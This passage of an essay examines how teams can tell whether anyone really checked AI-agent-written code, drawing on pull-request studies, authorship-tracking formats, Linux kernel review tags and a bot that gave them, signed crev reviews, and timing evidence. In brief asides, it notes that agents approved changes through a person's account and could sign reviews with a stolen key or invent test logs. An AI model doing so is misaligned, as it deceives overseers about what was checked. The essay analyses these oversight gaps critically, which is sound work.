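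Counting comments also misses reviewers who fix the code themselves. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent-written pull requests, after excluding any that only bots had reviewed. In 7.7%, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before the merge. These interventions mostly concerned missing tests, configuration or the project's conventions, and less often the code's core function. Another 79.1% showed neither feedback that led to revisions nor commits by a reviewer, which could mean that the reviewer checked good code carefully or approved it with little or no checking.

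Rejections are no easier to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected pull requests and could attribute only 35.7% to a visible failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Treating every rejection as a caught error would therefore be a mistake when estimating d, the reviewer's detection rate.

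### Is the person who prompted the agent a reviewer?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to roughly 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by humans.

That seems hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues, who found no human review on about 69% of human-written pull requests. Such a large gap for human-written work must come mostly from differences in which projects each team studied and what it counted. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved them. They also included pull requests that nobody merged.

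The falling trend doesn't show that reviewers have become more careful either. Agarwal and colleagues contrast it with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects now require human review while reviewers get used to agents and become less careful.

Review rates also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Suppose a colleague looks at 45 out of 100 agent-written changes, the person who prompted the agent is the only one who looks at another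 40, and nobody looks at the remaining 15. The review rate is 85% if the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer and 45% if not.

Developers who review work they requested from an agent may be good at catching departures from the request but bad at catching mistakes in it. A developer who told the agent to keep every phone number is well placed to notice that the migration deletes them. But one who forgot that the table contains phone numbers may overlook them again during the review. A colleague who never saw the request might catch more of its mistakes but fewer departures from it. For its own coding agent, GitHub treats the developer more like an author than a reviewer. According to *Who Approved This?*, it doesn't count the approval of the person who requested the work towards the required reviews.

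The records may not even show that this situation exists. Chung and Hassan determined who had started each pull request from the account behind the first commit. By this method, agents started at least 96% of pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Part of that difference may come from which account each tool uses. At Bashi AI, Claude Code sessions worked through people's accounts, so this method would attribute most of their work to people.

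The merge record is weak evidence of who reviewed a pull request, because a submitter can merge a change that someone else has reviewed closely. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters merged 77.51% of the merged agent-written pull requests themselves, compared with 57.63% of human-written ones, and warns that this may limit independent oversight. But at Bashi AI, the lead's account merged nearly everything, including many pull requests that the same account had submitted and an engineer had approved.

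### Who does the work of checking

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about the burden of reviewing AI-written changes. Most of the burden they describe comes from what the contributor left out: the reason for the change, evidence that it works, and a person to maintain it after it is merged. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to supply what is missing.

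Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, testing beyond the automatic checks and a contributor who answered questions. Otherwise they might postpone it, pass it to someone else or examine it more as an auditor would. Much of this sorting happens before anyone writes a comment. A pull request that has sat untouched for a week may look neglected even though a maintainer has read the description and decided that a review isn't worth the time.

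Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people checked the AI-generated code more closely or that it needed more correction.

GitHub records don't show whether someone understood a change, but people can be asked about it in a survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up.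 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found in its own survey that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% say they always check it before committing it.

Both results are self-reports from surveys that vendors paid for. They are reasonable evidence that many developers feel uneasy, but not evidence of how much code people merge without understanding it.

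### Reading silence and comments

When most of the work is good, approval without comment is usually weak evidence that a reviewer didn't check it carefully, because careful reviewers will often have nothing to say. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all reviewers check migrations carefully, and that the careful ones comment on 40% of the migrations they see while the careless ones comment on 10%. By Bayes' theorem, a reviewer who says nothing about a migration still has a 40% chance of having checked it carefully, down from 50%. Silence is stronger evidence if the migration contains a glaring error that a careful reviewer would almost certainly have mentioned.

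In the same example, a comment about the migration raises the chance of a careful check to 80%. People go wrong when they apply that reasoning to the whole pull request. The six-minute reviewer's only comment was about the retry logic, so it can't show that anyone checked the migration for lost data. It might suggest that the reviewer is generally careful, but it also suggests that some of the six minutes went to the retry logic rather than the migration. Duma and colleagues' method would still count the pull request as having human review, and would do so even if the reviewer had only written "thanks".

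A review comment can be very good evidence, but only about the part of the change it addresses. One of Bashi AI's engineers found that a test had passed in the automated system but failed in three out of five runs on a local machine. It is hard to report that without running the test. Both engineers said that their reviews had mattered when they compared a change with something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. A comment from the six-minute reviewer would be similar evidence if it gave the count of phone numbers before and after a trial run of the migration. It would show that a trial run had probably taken place, though an agent may have done it if the reviewer uses agents to draft reviews.

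## Can records of who wrote each part show what was checked?

At Bashi AI, GitHub's records could not show whether a person or an agent using that person's account had acted. Some newer tools partly address this by recording whether a person or an AI agent wrote each line of code. These records are much more detailed than an approval, which covers a whole pull request. But a person who wrote or edited a line has not necessarily checked it.

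### How Git AI tracks each line

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git, the program most software projects use to store versions of their code. It doesn't guess from the style of the code which lines came from an AI system. It relies on coding agents to report what they wrote. Git AI's announcement of version 1.0 describes the process:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI takes a snapshot called a checkpoint. It attributes anything that has changed since the previous checkpoint to a person.
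2. The agent makes its edit. Git AI takes another checkpoint and attributes the difference to the agent.
3. When the developer commits the code, Git AI reduces the checkpoints to an authorship log, which lists the lines that each conversation with an agent produced.
4. Git AI attaches the log to the commit as a git note, an annotation that leaves the code and the commit message unchanged.
5. To find out later who wrote a line, Git AI runs `git blame`, a command that finds the commit that last changed each line. It then looks the line up in that commit's log.

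For the 80-line migration, the log would show that one agent session wrote lines 1 to 80. According to Git AI's current documentation, the note also gives the agent, the model, the person who ran the session and a link to the full conversation.

Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to the project's website. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that the founders joined the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to give companies data on how well agents perform and whether they are worth their cost. Git AI also tracks Codex's competitors, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in Git AI's figures.

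One of those figures is how much agent-written code survives review and lasts in production, but code can survive because nobody looked at it. A migration usually runs once and developers rarely touch it again, so all of its code could count as surviving even if it had deleted every phone number.

### A standard format for authorship

Different tools need a common format to read each other's records. *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 of the specification in January 2026 as a request for comments. A record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the range of lines each conversation produced. A range can include a content hash, a short code computed from the text, so that tools can recognise the lines if they move. Each contributor is labelled `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`.

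Here is the main part of a record for two files from the six-minute review, without the identifier, the time and the version of the code:

```json
"files": [
  { "path": "migrate_customers.sql",
    "conversations": [
      { "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
        "ranges": [ { "start_line": 1, "end_line": 80 } ] } ] },
  { "path": "config.yaml",
    "conversations": [
      { "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
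        "ranges": [
          { "start_line": 1, "end_line": 11 },
          { "start_line": 12, "end_line": 13,
            "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
          { "start_line": 14, "end_line": 20 } ] } ] }
]
```

The agent wrote the migration and most of the configuration, and the reviewer edited lines 12 and 13. The format has no field to show whether anyone reviewed a line, and Cursor lists quality assessment among the specification's non-goals. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) described the same four contributor types in April and recommended that teams using coding agents assess tools that implement the format.

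A company could add a "reviewed" entry to Agent Trace's metadata section, which allows extra information, but other tools could not interpret it. The specification's own sample record has a similar problem, because its metadata includes a "confidence" of 0.95 without defining it. The number could mean confidence that the attribution is right, but a reader might take it for confidence that the code works.

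*Predicate Specification* (May 2026), a draft format, records whether a human approved AI-written code. But it attaches the approval to a commit, which may contain a migration, a configuration file and 160 lines of tests. Like GitHub's approval button, it therefore doesn't show which of those parts the person checked.

Photographs and video have a similar standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Who Shaped What* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to preserve a verifiable history of a file's creation and later edits. Someone can use that history to confirm that a photograph was cropped and brightened, but not whether anybody compared it with the event it supposedly shows. A picture editor who makes that comparison and finds nothing wrong has no reason to alter the file, so a list of edits would not reveal the check.

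Watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, carry even less information. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) imagine researchers who use a language model to tidy a paper's prose. A watermark on the paper would not show that the researchers had independently checked its facts. Germani and Spitale add that a lightly edited AI draft may still trigger a detector while a heavily rewritten one escapes, so the signal doesn't reliably measure how much a person changed.

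### Is an edited line a checked line?

People usually have to look at a line to change it, so an edit is some evidence of a check. But looking at a line counts as a check only if it could expose a particular kind of error. The table lists six possible histories for the migration and the label that the final lines would probably receive in each.

| What happened | Label | Did anyone check for lost phone numbers? |
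|---|---|---|
| The reviewer renames a variable | `mixed` | No |
| The reviewer notices the loss and corrects the script by hand | `mixed` | Yes, in the earlier version |
| The reviewer notices the loss and tells the agent to fix it | `ai` | Yes, in the earlier version |
| The reviewer counts the phone numbers before and after a trial run, and changes nothing | `ai` | Yes |
| An agent reworks a script that the developer wrote by hand and tested | `mixed` | Not since the agent's changes |
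| The developer pastes in a chatbot's script without reading it | `human`, under Git AI's rule | No |

Agent Trace's `mixed` label covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI system edited. In the second case, the person may never have seen the result. Agent Trace doesn't specify how much editing makes a line mixed, or how finely a tool must divide code into ranges. If a person changes one line in a block of 80 AI-written lines, one tool might label only that line `mixed`, while another might label all 80.

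Even a thoughtful edit is mainly evidence about the line it replaced. Suppose the agent set a timeout, the longest the program will wait for another server, to 30 seconds, and the reviewer changed it to 10. The reviewer probably considered the agent's number and rejected it. But perhaps nobody has checked the new number. If the other server often takes 15 seconds to respond, the reviewer has introduced a fault on a line that now looks checked.

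Edits are also a poor measure of coverage. The six-minute reviewer edited two of the 300 lines, or 0.7%. Someone who spent an afternoon testing the migration and found nothing to fix would score zero, while someone who renamed a variable on 60 lines with find-and-replace would score 20%. The measure gets worse as agents improve, because a careful reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct. Reviewers added commits to only 7.7% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, so most of the rest would already have no reviewer's edits to count.

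### How the records go wrong

The labels themselves can be wrong, for example when someone pastes in text. Git AI attributes changes between checkpoints to a person, and Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* states that the tool uses no file watchers or AI detection. If a developer copies code from a chatbot in a web browser, Git AI will therefore presumably count it as the developer's own. Version 1.0 does preserve attribution when someone copies AI-written code from one part of a project to another, because it already has a record of where that code came from.

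Missing records cause a similar error. If a colleague uses an agent on a computer without Git AI, there is no authorship log to add to the `git blame` output, so the lines appear under the colleague's name alone. Agent Trace's `unknown` label would be more accurate, as long as the tool reading the records applies that label when it finds no record.

Reformatting can make it harder to trace who wrote a line. Many projects run a formatter, a program that standardises spacing and line breaks. To find a line's author, Agent Trace starts with the commit that last changed the line. After a formatter has run, that may be the formatting commit, which has no record of the agent's conversation. A content hash may not help either, because the text has changed. Better tools can reduce this problem. Agent Trace lets a tool record which formatter it ran, and Git AI's founder set out to preserve attribution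 through reformatting.

Developers also often squash several commits into one before merging, to keep the project's history tidy. Squashing creates a new commit, but the notes are attached to the old ones. Git AI handles this by combining the old logs and attaching the result to the new commit. This is harder when GitHub squashes the commits on its own servers, and an earlier version of Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations* warned that teams needed an extra automated step in that case. Agent Trace leaves it to whoever builds the tool to handle rewritten history.

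Squashing commits can destroy evidence of checking even when it preserves authorship. Suppose the agent's first commit drops the phone numbers, the reviewer objects, and the agent's second commit restores them. That sequence is strong evidence that the reviewer caught the error. After a squash, the main history contains a single commit with a correct migration, and the log attributes every line to the agent. A reader has to go back to the pull request to see that the reviewer caught anything.

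### What people make of their own records

Even an accurate record of activity may not match what people think they contributed. Sahni and colleagues had 20 people at a large software company edit images with Roop, an experimental tool in which AI suggests changes to different regions of a picture. Afterwards, participants circled the regions they considered mainly their own creative decisions, mainly the AI's, or shared. Only then did they see a heat map of their recorded activity. Roop gave each region where the AI had made suggestions a score:

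score = chat messages + previews + requests for similar suggestions + 1 if the person rejected a suggestion + 1 if they applied one

Roop coloured the regions by rank, not by score. If a picture had only two scored regions, with scores of 5 and 6, they would appear at opposite ends of the colour scale. Regions that participants had selected with a brush and given their own typed instruction automatically got the highest intensity. A heat map of code review built this way would always make some part of the work look thoroughly examined, however little the reviewer had done.

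Eleven participants distinguished between choosing a change and deciding how it looked. One had asked for zombies but had no particular kind in mind. Another had asked for cement and wreckage and called the map "very spot on of what I touched", but still thought the AI deserved more of the credit. Participants who were similarly active could also assign credit differently. One kept redirecting the AI's suggestions for a street and felt responsible for the result. Another went back and forth over a road, gave up, and credited the AI with the version they finally accepted.

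The same split appears in code review. A reviewer may tell an agent to limit the number of retries but leave the agent to decide how to count the attempts. The reviewer may have caught the original mistake without checking the fix. A long argument with an agent may end because the code is right or because the reviewer is tired of arguing.

The record helped people remember. Six participants reconsidered their involvement after seeing the history, and one had forgotten adding part of a car, even though they had made the edits in the same 60- to 75-minute session. A developer trying to recall a review from three months ago will probably do worse, so a log is a useful supplement to the developer's own account.

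Sahni and colleagues studied creative contribution rather than error-catching. Their interviewers introduced the map in terms of human and AI "creative effort", which may have provoked some of the objections. Records like these probably match checking even less well than they match contribution, because checking an image thoroughly, unlike contributing to it, doesn't require changing it.

### Where authorship records help

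Authorship records are most useful for finding the parts that most need checking. If an agent wrote all 80 lines of the migration, no person had to work out where the phone numbers should go. The team should assume that nobody has checked those lines unless there is other evidence that someone did. It can look for that evidence in the linked conversation, where the developer may have asked for a count of phone numbers before and after a trial run.

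The link to a session can also show when a check was less independent than it looked. If the log shows that the same session produced the migration and its tests, the passing tests deserve less weight, as the results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest. If the person who ran the session also approved the pull request, the team may want a second review from a colleague who never saw the original request.

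These records are also useful after a failure. A team that finds a data-loss bug in one migration can search for others that came from the same model or a similar prompt, and check those first. Without the records, the team would have to search every migration or rely on people's memories of how they wrote each one.

Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each line is less helpful when agents write nearly everything. In the sample dashboard on Git AI's website, AI wrote between 71% and 90% of each pull request, and in the running example it wrote 298 of the 300 lines. A reviewer told to check the AI-written parts would still have to check most of the code.

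A team shouldn't exempt lines labelled `human` from review either. People make mistakes, and some of those lines may have come from a chatbot. Germani and Spitale warn that labelling AI-generated content can encourage misplaced trust in unlabelled content. If reviewers skip human-labelled code, a developer who pastes in a chatbot's script from a browser could unintentionally exempt it from review.

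## What does a signed statement of review certify?

An authorship label doesn't let a reviewer declare what they did. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long used a separate declaration for reviews. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and the maintainer of each area decides whether to accept them. A reviewer who is satisfied with a patch can reply with a line that starts "Reviewed-by:" and gives their name and email address. The line then goes into the kernel's permanent history.

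Those two words stand for a longer text. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote it, circulated a first draft, *Reviewer's statement of oversight v0.01* (2007), in which the reviewer declares four things:

1. They carried out a technical review of whether the patch is suitable and ready for the kernel.
2. They told the submitter about any problems and are satisfied with the response.
3. They believe the patch is worthwhile and free of serious known issues, though it may have room for improvement.
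4. They believe the patch is sound, but do not guarantee it.

Only the first clause describes a check, and it doesn't specify which errors the reviewer looked for. The third covers known issues, so someone who knows of none because they barely looked could sign it truthfully. If the six-minute reviewer had given a Reviewed-by tag, they would have claimed a technical review of the whole change, which is more than a reviewer claims by clicking GitHub's "Approve" button. A colleague still couldn't tell from the tag whether anyone had looked for lost phone numbers.

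Two other tags can be mistaken for evidence of review. A person who adds "Signed-off-by" certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a declaration that they have the right to submit the code. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only humans may add this tag, and whoever submits AI-generated code is responsible for reviewing all of it. But a person can truthfully certify their right to submit a migration that they pasted in without reading. "Assisted-by" discloses that an AI tool helped with the patch, but not whether anyone reviewed it.

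### The bot that signed reviews

In March, Roman Gushchin, who works at Google, announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer for kernel patches, in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. In May, it posted Reviewed-by tags on patches where it had found no problems. Gushchin wanted maintainers to see that result without having to visit Sashiko's website.

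In *Stop false review statements*, the maintainer Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026) objected that a bot can't make the reviewer's statement, citing the documentation, where it begins "By offering my Reviewed-by: tag, I state that". Kozlowski argued that a tool can't state anything or hold an opinion, and that in English a reviewer is a person. Replying in the same thread, Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) added a practical reason: a name on a patch is a "binding responsibility" because many tools later copy the people in Reviewed-by tags into messages about that code. If the address belongs to a bot, those messages may never reach a developer.

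Guenter Roeck (2026), who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, answered that no written rule stopped AI agents from giving the tag. Roeck had welcomed Sashiko's reviews, had seen it find real bugs in patches that people had apparently already reviewed, and trusted its feedback more than theirs.

They also disagreed about how accurate the bot was. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80–90% of its reports were false alarms, while Roeck thought 80–90% were correct. Both were rough impressions, possibly of different kinds of patch. Neither figure shows how reliable the tag was, because Sashiko gave the tag only when it had nothing to report. Suppose 10 out of 100 patches contain a serious bug, and a bot flags 8 of those and 45 of the 90 good ones. About 85% of its alarms are false, which is within Kozlowski's range. But only two of the 47 patches it passes are bad, so a pass lowers the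 risk of a serious bug from 10% to about 4%. A second bot that flags two of the bad patches and none of the good ones would raise no false alarms, but its pass would lower the risk only to about 8%.

Kozlowski considered poor quality the lesser objection. Jani Nikula, who works on graphics code, said that a maintainer can check for a bug that a reviewer reports, but a bare "LGTM" from a person or an AI doesn't show how rigorous the review was. With human reviewers, maintainers rely on what they remember of each person's track record. Laurent Pinchart, another developer in the thread, said a maintainer may accept some people's tags without looking at the patch and ignore other people's completely. Nikula doubted that Sashiko could build up such a record, because its reviews depend heavily on the model and the computing budget behind it, and both can change while the name stays the same.

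Gushchin paused the tags on the day of the complaint. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, suggested that Sashiko report a clean result in ordinary text that the kernel's tools would not collect as a tag, and Gushchin agreed. The next day Corbet (2026) wrote that everyone who had agreed to the original policy had human reviewers in mind, and suggested "Scanned-by" as an alternative. Theodore Tso, who maintains one of the kernel's file systems, pointed out that such a tag wouldn't show what the scan had found.

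The agreement did not produce the written rule Roeck had asked for. In August 2026, the kernel's guide to AI coding assistants still contained nothing about AI agents and Reviewed-by tags.

Some kernel developers also use the tag to show that enough people took part. In parts of the graphics code, at least two people must be involved before a change goes in, and a Reviewed-by tag is one way to record the second. Nikula expected that requirement to survive whatever tags people invent for AI. The requirement doesn't ensure that the second person checks the change. If the author trusts the AI system and the reviewer trusts the author, a patch can have two names on it without either person having examined it.

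### Trouble with Assisted-by

Contributors originally had to name the AI tool and the model version in the Assisted-by tag. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM" (large language model) because the names gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet circulated the change as *coding-assistants* (2026) and noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches. The new wording was in the guide by August.

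Ryabitsev suggested adding how the model was used, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. That would help a reviewer more than the model's name would, because it could show when AI wrote both the code and its tests. In a related discussion, a developer proposed noting the degree of AI use, and jokingly included an option for contributors who don't know what their patch does. Brauner (2026) replied that the kernel should drop the general rule and let each subsystem set its own.

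By October the developer Sasha Levin was proposing to remove the AI tag requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits to the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag, although AI use was probably much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so a missing tag was poor evidence that a person had written the code. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July as useful in the areas they maintain, now supported removing it. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) treats the removal as decided, but Linuxiac cautioned on 16 October that it had not yet been merged.

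Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to a report by the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Contributors would put this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent history, so anyone investigating a bug years later would have to find that email.

### Grading a review

Crev is an open-source system for publishing signed reviews of software packages, the ready-made components developers use to build programs. Reviewers give separate grades for their thoroughness, their understanding of the code and the package overall, so they can record that a good impression came from a quick look. They can't do this with Reviewed-by or GitHub's approval. In crev's source code, the preset for a positive review sets thoroughness to low and understanding to medium.

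Reviewers rate their own thoroughness and understanding, however. In an example from crev's documentation, a reviewer claims high thoroughness and high understanding and comments, "I'm the author, and this crate is trivial" (a crate is a package in the programming language Rust). The author probably does understand the package, but the review isn't an independent check, and a reader can tell that only from the comment.

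Crev's format now also has a field for an AI reviewer, which records the model, optionally its version, and whether a person guided the agent in an interactive session. So crev allows AI reviews and labels them, whereas the kernel's developers kept the bot from using their reviewers' tag. The `human-guided` label is coarse because it could apply both to someone who ran the migration on test data and questioned the agent about the result, and to someone who typed "continue" four times. The kernel's experience with voluntary disclosure suggests that a review without the field may also be an AI system's work.

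A user of cargo-crev, the version of crev for Rust, reported a flaw in how the tool combines reviews. Suppose one trusted reviewer examines version 1.0 of a package with medium thoroughness and understanding. Another examines only the trivial changes between 1.0 and 1.0.1, and reports high thoroughness and understanding. Version 1.0.1 then passes a test that requires high understanding. If the package has 5,000 lines and the update changed 10 of them, the reviewers have claimed high understanding of only 0.2% of the code.

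Both reviewers were honest, but a grade for ten lines was wrongly applied to all 5,000. The maintainer agreed, and planned to use the lowest grade in the chain of reviews, which here would be medium. That is safer, but it doesn't record that someone understood the ten new lines well. A tool could keep both grades by recording medium for 4,990 lines and high for 10. GitHub's approvals have the same problem, since each one applies to the whole change.

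### What the cryptography secures

Each crev review of a package includes a digest, which is a content hash like Agent Trace's but for the whole package, and the reviewer's signature, made with a private key. If someone changes one character of the package or raises a grade in the review, the digest or the signature, respectively, no longer matches. Anyone with the reviewer's public key can therefore confirm that the holder of the private key signed this statement about exactly this code. By contrast, the kernel's Reviewed-by tag is a line of text that anyone could type, and it doesn't identify the version the reviewer saw.

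The date in a crev review is less secure, because the signature shows only that the signer put it there. The signer's clock may have been wrong, or the signer may have backdated the review. To prove that a review existed before a release, a team needs an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a public log, to record when the review arrived.

A signature made with a person's private key doesn't prove that the person signed. At Bashi AI, Claude Code sessions approved changes through the technical lead's account, and an agent with access to a private key could sign reviews in the same way. A hardware key that its owner must touch for each signature makes this harder, but the owner can still touch it without reading anything.

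Cryptography can't establish whether the signer looked at the code. The six-minute reviewer could have signed a statement with a valid key, a matching digest and an independent timestamp, and still have approved a migration that deletes phone numbers. The signature would make it hard for the reviewer to deny having made the statement, which helps in assigning responsibility, but it would not raise d, the reviewer's chance of catching an error.

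### When the code changes after signing

Suppose a colleague reviews the 300 lines again and signs a separate statement for each part, with its own digest, plus one about the test results. The agent then edits three lines of the retry logic.

| Part | What the colleague signed | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Retry logic, 40 lines | "I read this code, and it limits the number of attempts" | Void |
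| Migration, 80 lines | "A trial run kept every phone number" | Stands |
| Configuration, 20 lines | "These settings match the design document" | Stands |
| Tests, 160 lines | "These tests cover every case in the specification" | Stands |
| Whole change | "All the tests passed" | Void until someone reruns them |

The colleague now has to rerun the tests and reread 40 lines instead of 300. If a single digest covered the whole change, the edit would void everything, much as GitHub cancels an entire approval in projects that use that protection. This seemingly stricter rule may encourage people to sign again without looking. Leaving the old approval in place would be worse, because it would appear to cover three lines the colleague never saw.

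A check can depend on code elsewhere, so comparing digests part by part can miss changes that matter. If the migration calls a shared function to copy customer records, an edit to that function could lose the phone numbers without altering any of the 80 lines. The colleague should list what the trial run relied on, and the statement should lapse when any of it changes. But if the list includes half the project, almost every edit will void the statement. Reformatting can also void statements, unless the tool standardises the layout before computing the digest.

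### What makes a signature costly to give falsely

A signed claim is stronger evidence if the signer would lose something by making it falsely. Someone who considers only their own interests gains from claiming a check they skipped when

time saved > chance of being found out × cost of being found out

Suppose a trial run of the migration takes two hours. The migration has a 10% chance of losing data, and in half of those cases somebody traces the loss back to the reviewer's claim to have done the run. A reviewer who skips the run then has a 5% chance of being found out, so being found out would have to be as bad for them as 40 hours' work to deter them. If the team also asks to see the saved output for one in five signed runs, the chance rises to at least 20%, and a penalty as bad as ten hours' work is enough. Most migrations lose no data, and spot checks can expose a false claim even then.

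Signed statements of review work only if they are specific. "I reviewed this change" gives a colleague no evidence to ask for. "I ran the migration on a copy of the customer database and counted 48,211 phone numbers before and after" implies a log, a database copy and a number that others can reproduce. A specific statement is also probably harder to write if it's untrue, because a person who skimmed the script may sincerely feel they reviewed it but would have to knowingly make up the count. An AI agent could invent a plausible log, so a team that cares about the answer should sometimes repeat the run.

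Kernel reviewers mostly risk their reputation, along with some of their time if they get messages about later bugs. But a reviewer's reputation is slow to reflect d. If one patch in ten is bad, a reviewer who approves everything will have made only about two mistakes after 20 patches. Tags also earn reviewers credit, which Kozlowski describes as a reward that helps newcomers grow in the community, so a reviewer may gain by giving many tags. A bot has no reputation of its own to protect, but the people who run it do, and Gushchin answered for Sashiko's tags.

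Penalizing people for faulty sign-offs can backfire if the penalty covers honest mistakes. Pinchart argues that the kernel needs more skilled reviewers, and that junior ones should be free to give Reviewed-by tags even if they miss some problems, as long as they genuinely try and improve. If a team punishes every missed error, careful people may refuse to sign or use vaguer wording. The team would do better to penalize only those who claim checks they never made, which is closer to what courts punish when lawyers sign filings they haven't read.

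## Can reading time, gaze or activity logs show what was checked?

A signed statement of review depends on the reviewer's honesty and memory. A computer can instead record the review as it happens, including how long it takes, where the reviewer looks, and which tests they run or sources they open. This record, called an activity trace, is useful evidence if it would have looked different if the reviewer had not checked the work.

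Time is the simplest trace, and it can rule out a claimed check but can't confirm one. Suppose a trial run of the migration takes two hours. A reviewer who approves the pull request six minutes after opening it can't have done the run in between, though they may have done it the day before. A reviewer who approves after two hours may have done the run, or may just have left the page open.

It's harder to tell whether six minutes was too short to read the code. Reading 300 lines in that time means a pace of 3,000 lines an hour, which sounds too fast. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers up to ten minutes each for files that averaged 77 lines. At that pace, 300 lines would take about 39 minutes. But the researchers set the ten-minute limit, and their eye-tracking results imply that people can look at code much faster. Reviewers'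 eyes rested on one 25-line stretch for about 25 seconds in total, and on another of six lines for about 15 seconds. At those rates, looking at 300 lines takes between 5 and 12.5 minutes. The six-minute reviewer could just about have looked at every line once, if the comment, the two edits and the test results took almost no time.

More generally, time puts an upper limit on coverage:

coverage ≤ time spent / (number of parts × shortest time needed to check one)

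If a lawyer spends ten minutes on a brief with 40 citations, and each citation takes at least a minute to look up, the lawyer has looked up at most ten of them. The time spent doesn't show which ones, and the limit of ten depends on how accurate the one-minute estimate is.

### 121,000 denials in two months

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used this kind of reasoning to question how the American health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna would pay to have it used for. Company doctors then signed denials for the mismatches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, about as long as the six-minute reviewer had for each line of code.

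The doctors worked in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims, so the average may not describe the time anyone spent on a particular claim. The volume of denials is stronger evidence. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the director had done nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months, they could have spent a full minute on at most 16% of the claims.

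That is good evidence that the director didn't read most of the patients' files. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, because Cigna had decided in advance which conditions justified which tests, and that list may have been sound. Alan Muney, whose team created it, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But if the doctors signed whatever the list produced, their signatures added no evidence that a denial was correct. One patient appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and an independent doctor eventually read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

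Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its answer to a class action over the system, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

No trial has yet tested these accounts. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let the lawsuit go ahead in part but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also dismissed all the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna and the two plaintiffs named there proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An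 earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may give more detail about how its doctors worked than a spreadsheet of totals does.

### What eye tracking can show

Unlike a clock, an eye tracker can show whether the reviewer looked at the migration at all. It records fixations, which are pauses of more than about 200 milliseconds on one point, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Total fixation time measures how long someone looked at a piece of code. Short saccades suggest they read it closely, while long ones suggest they skimmed or skipped.

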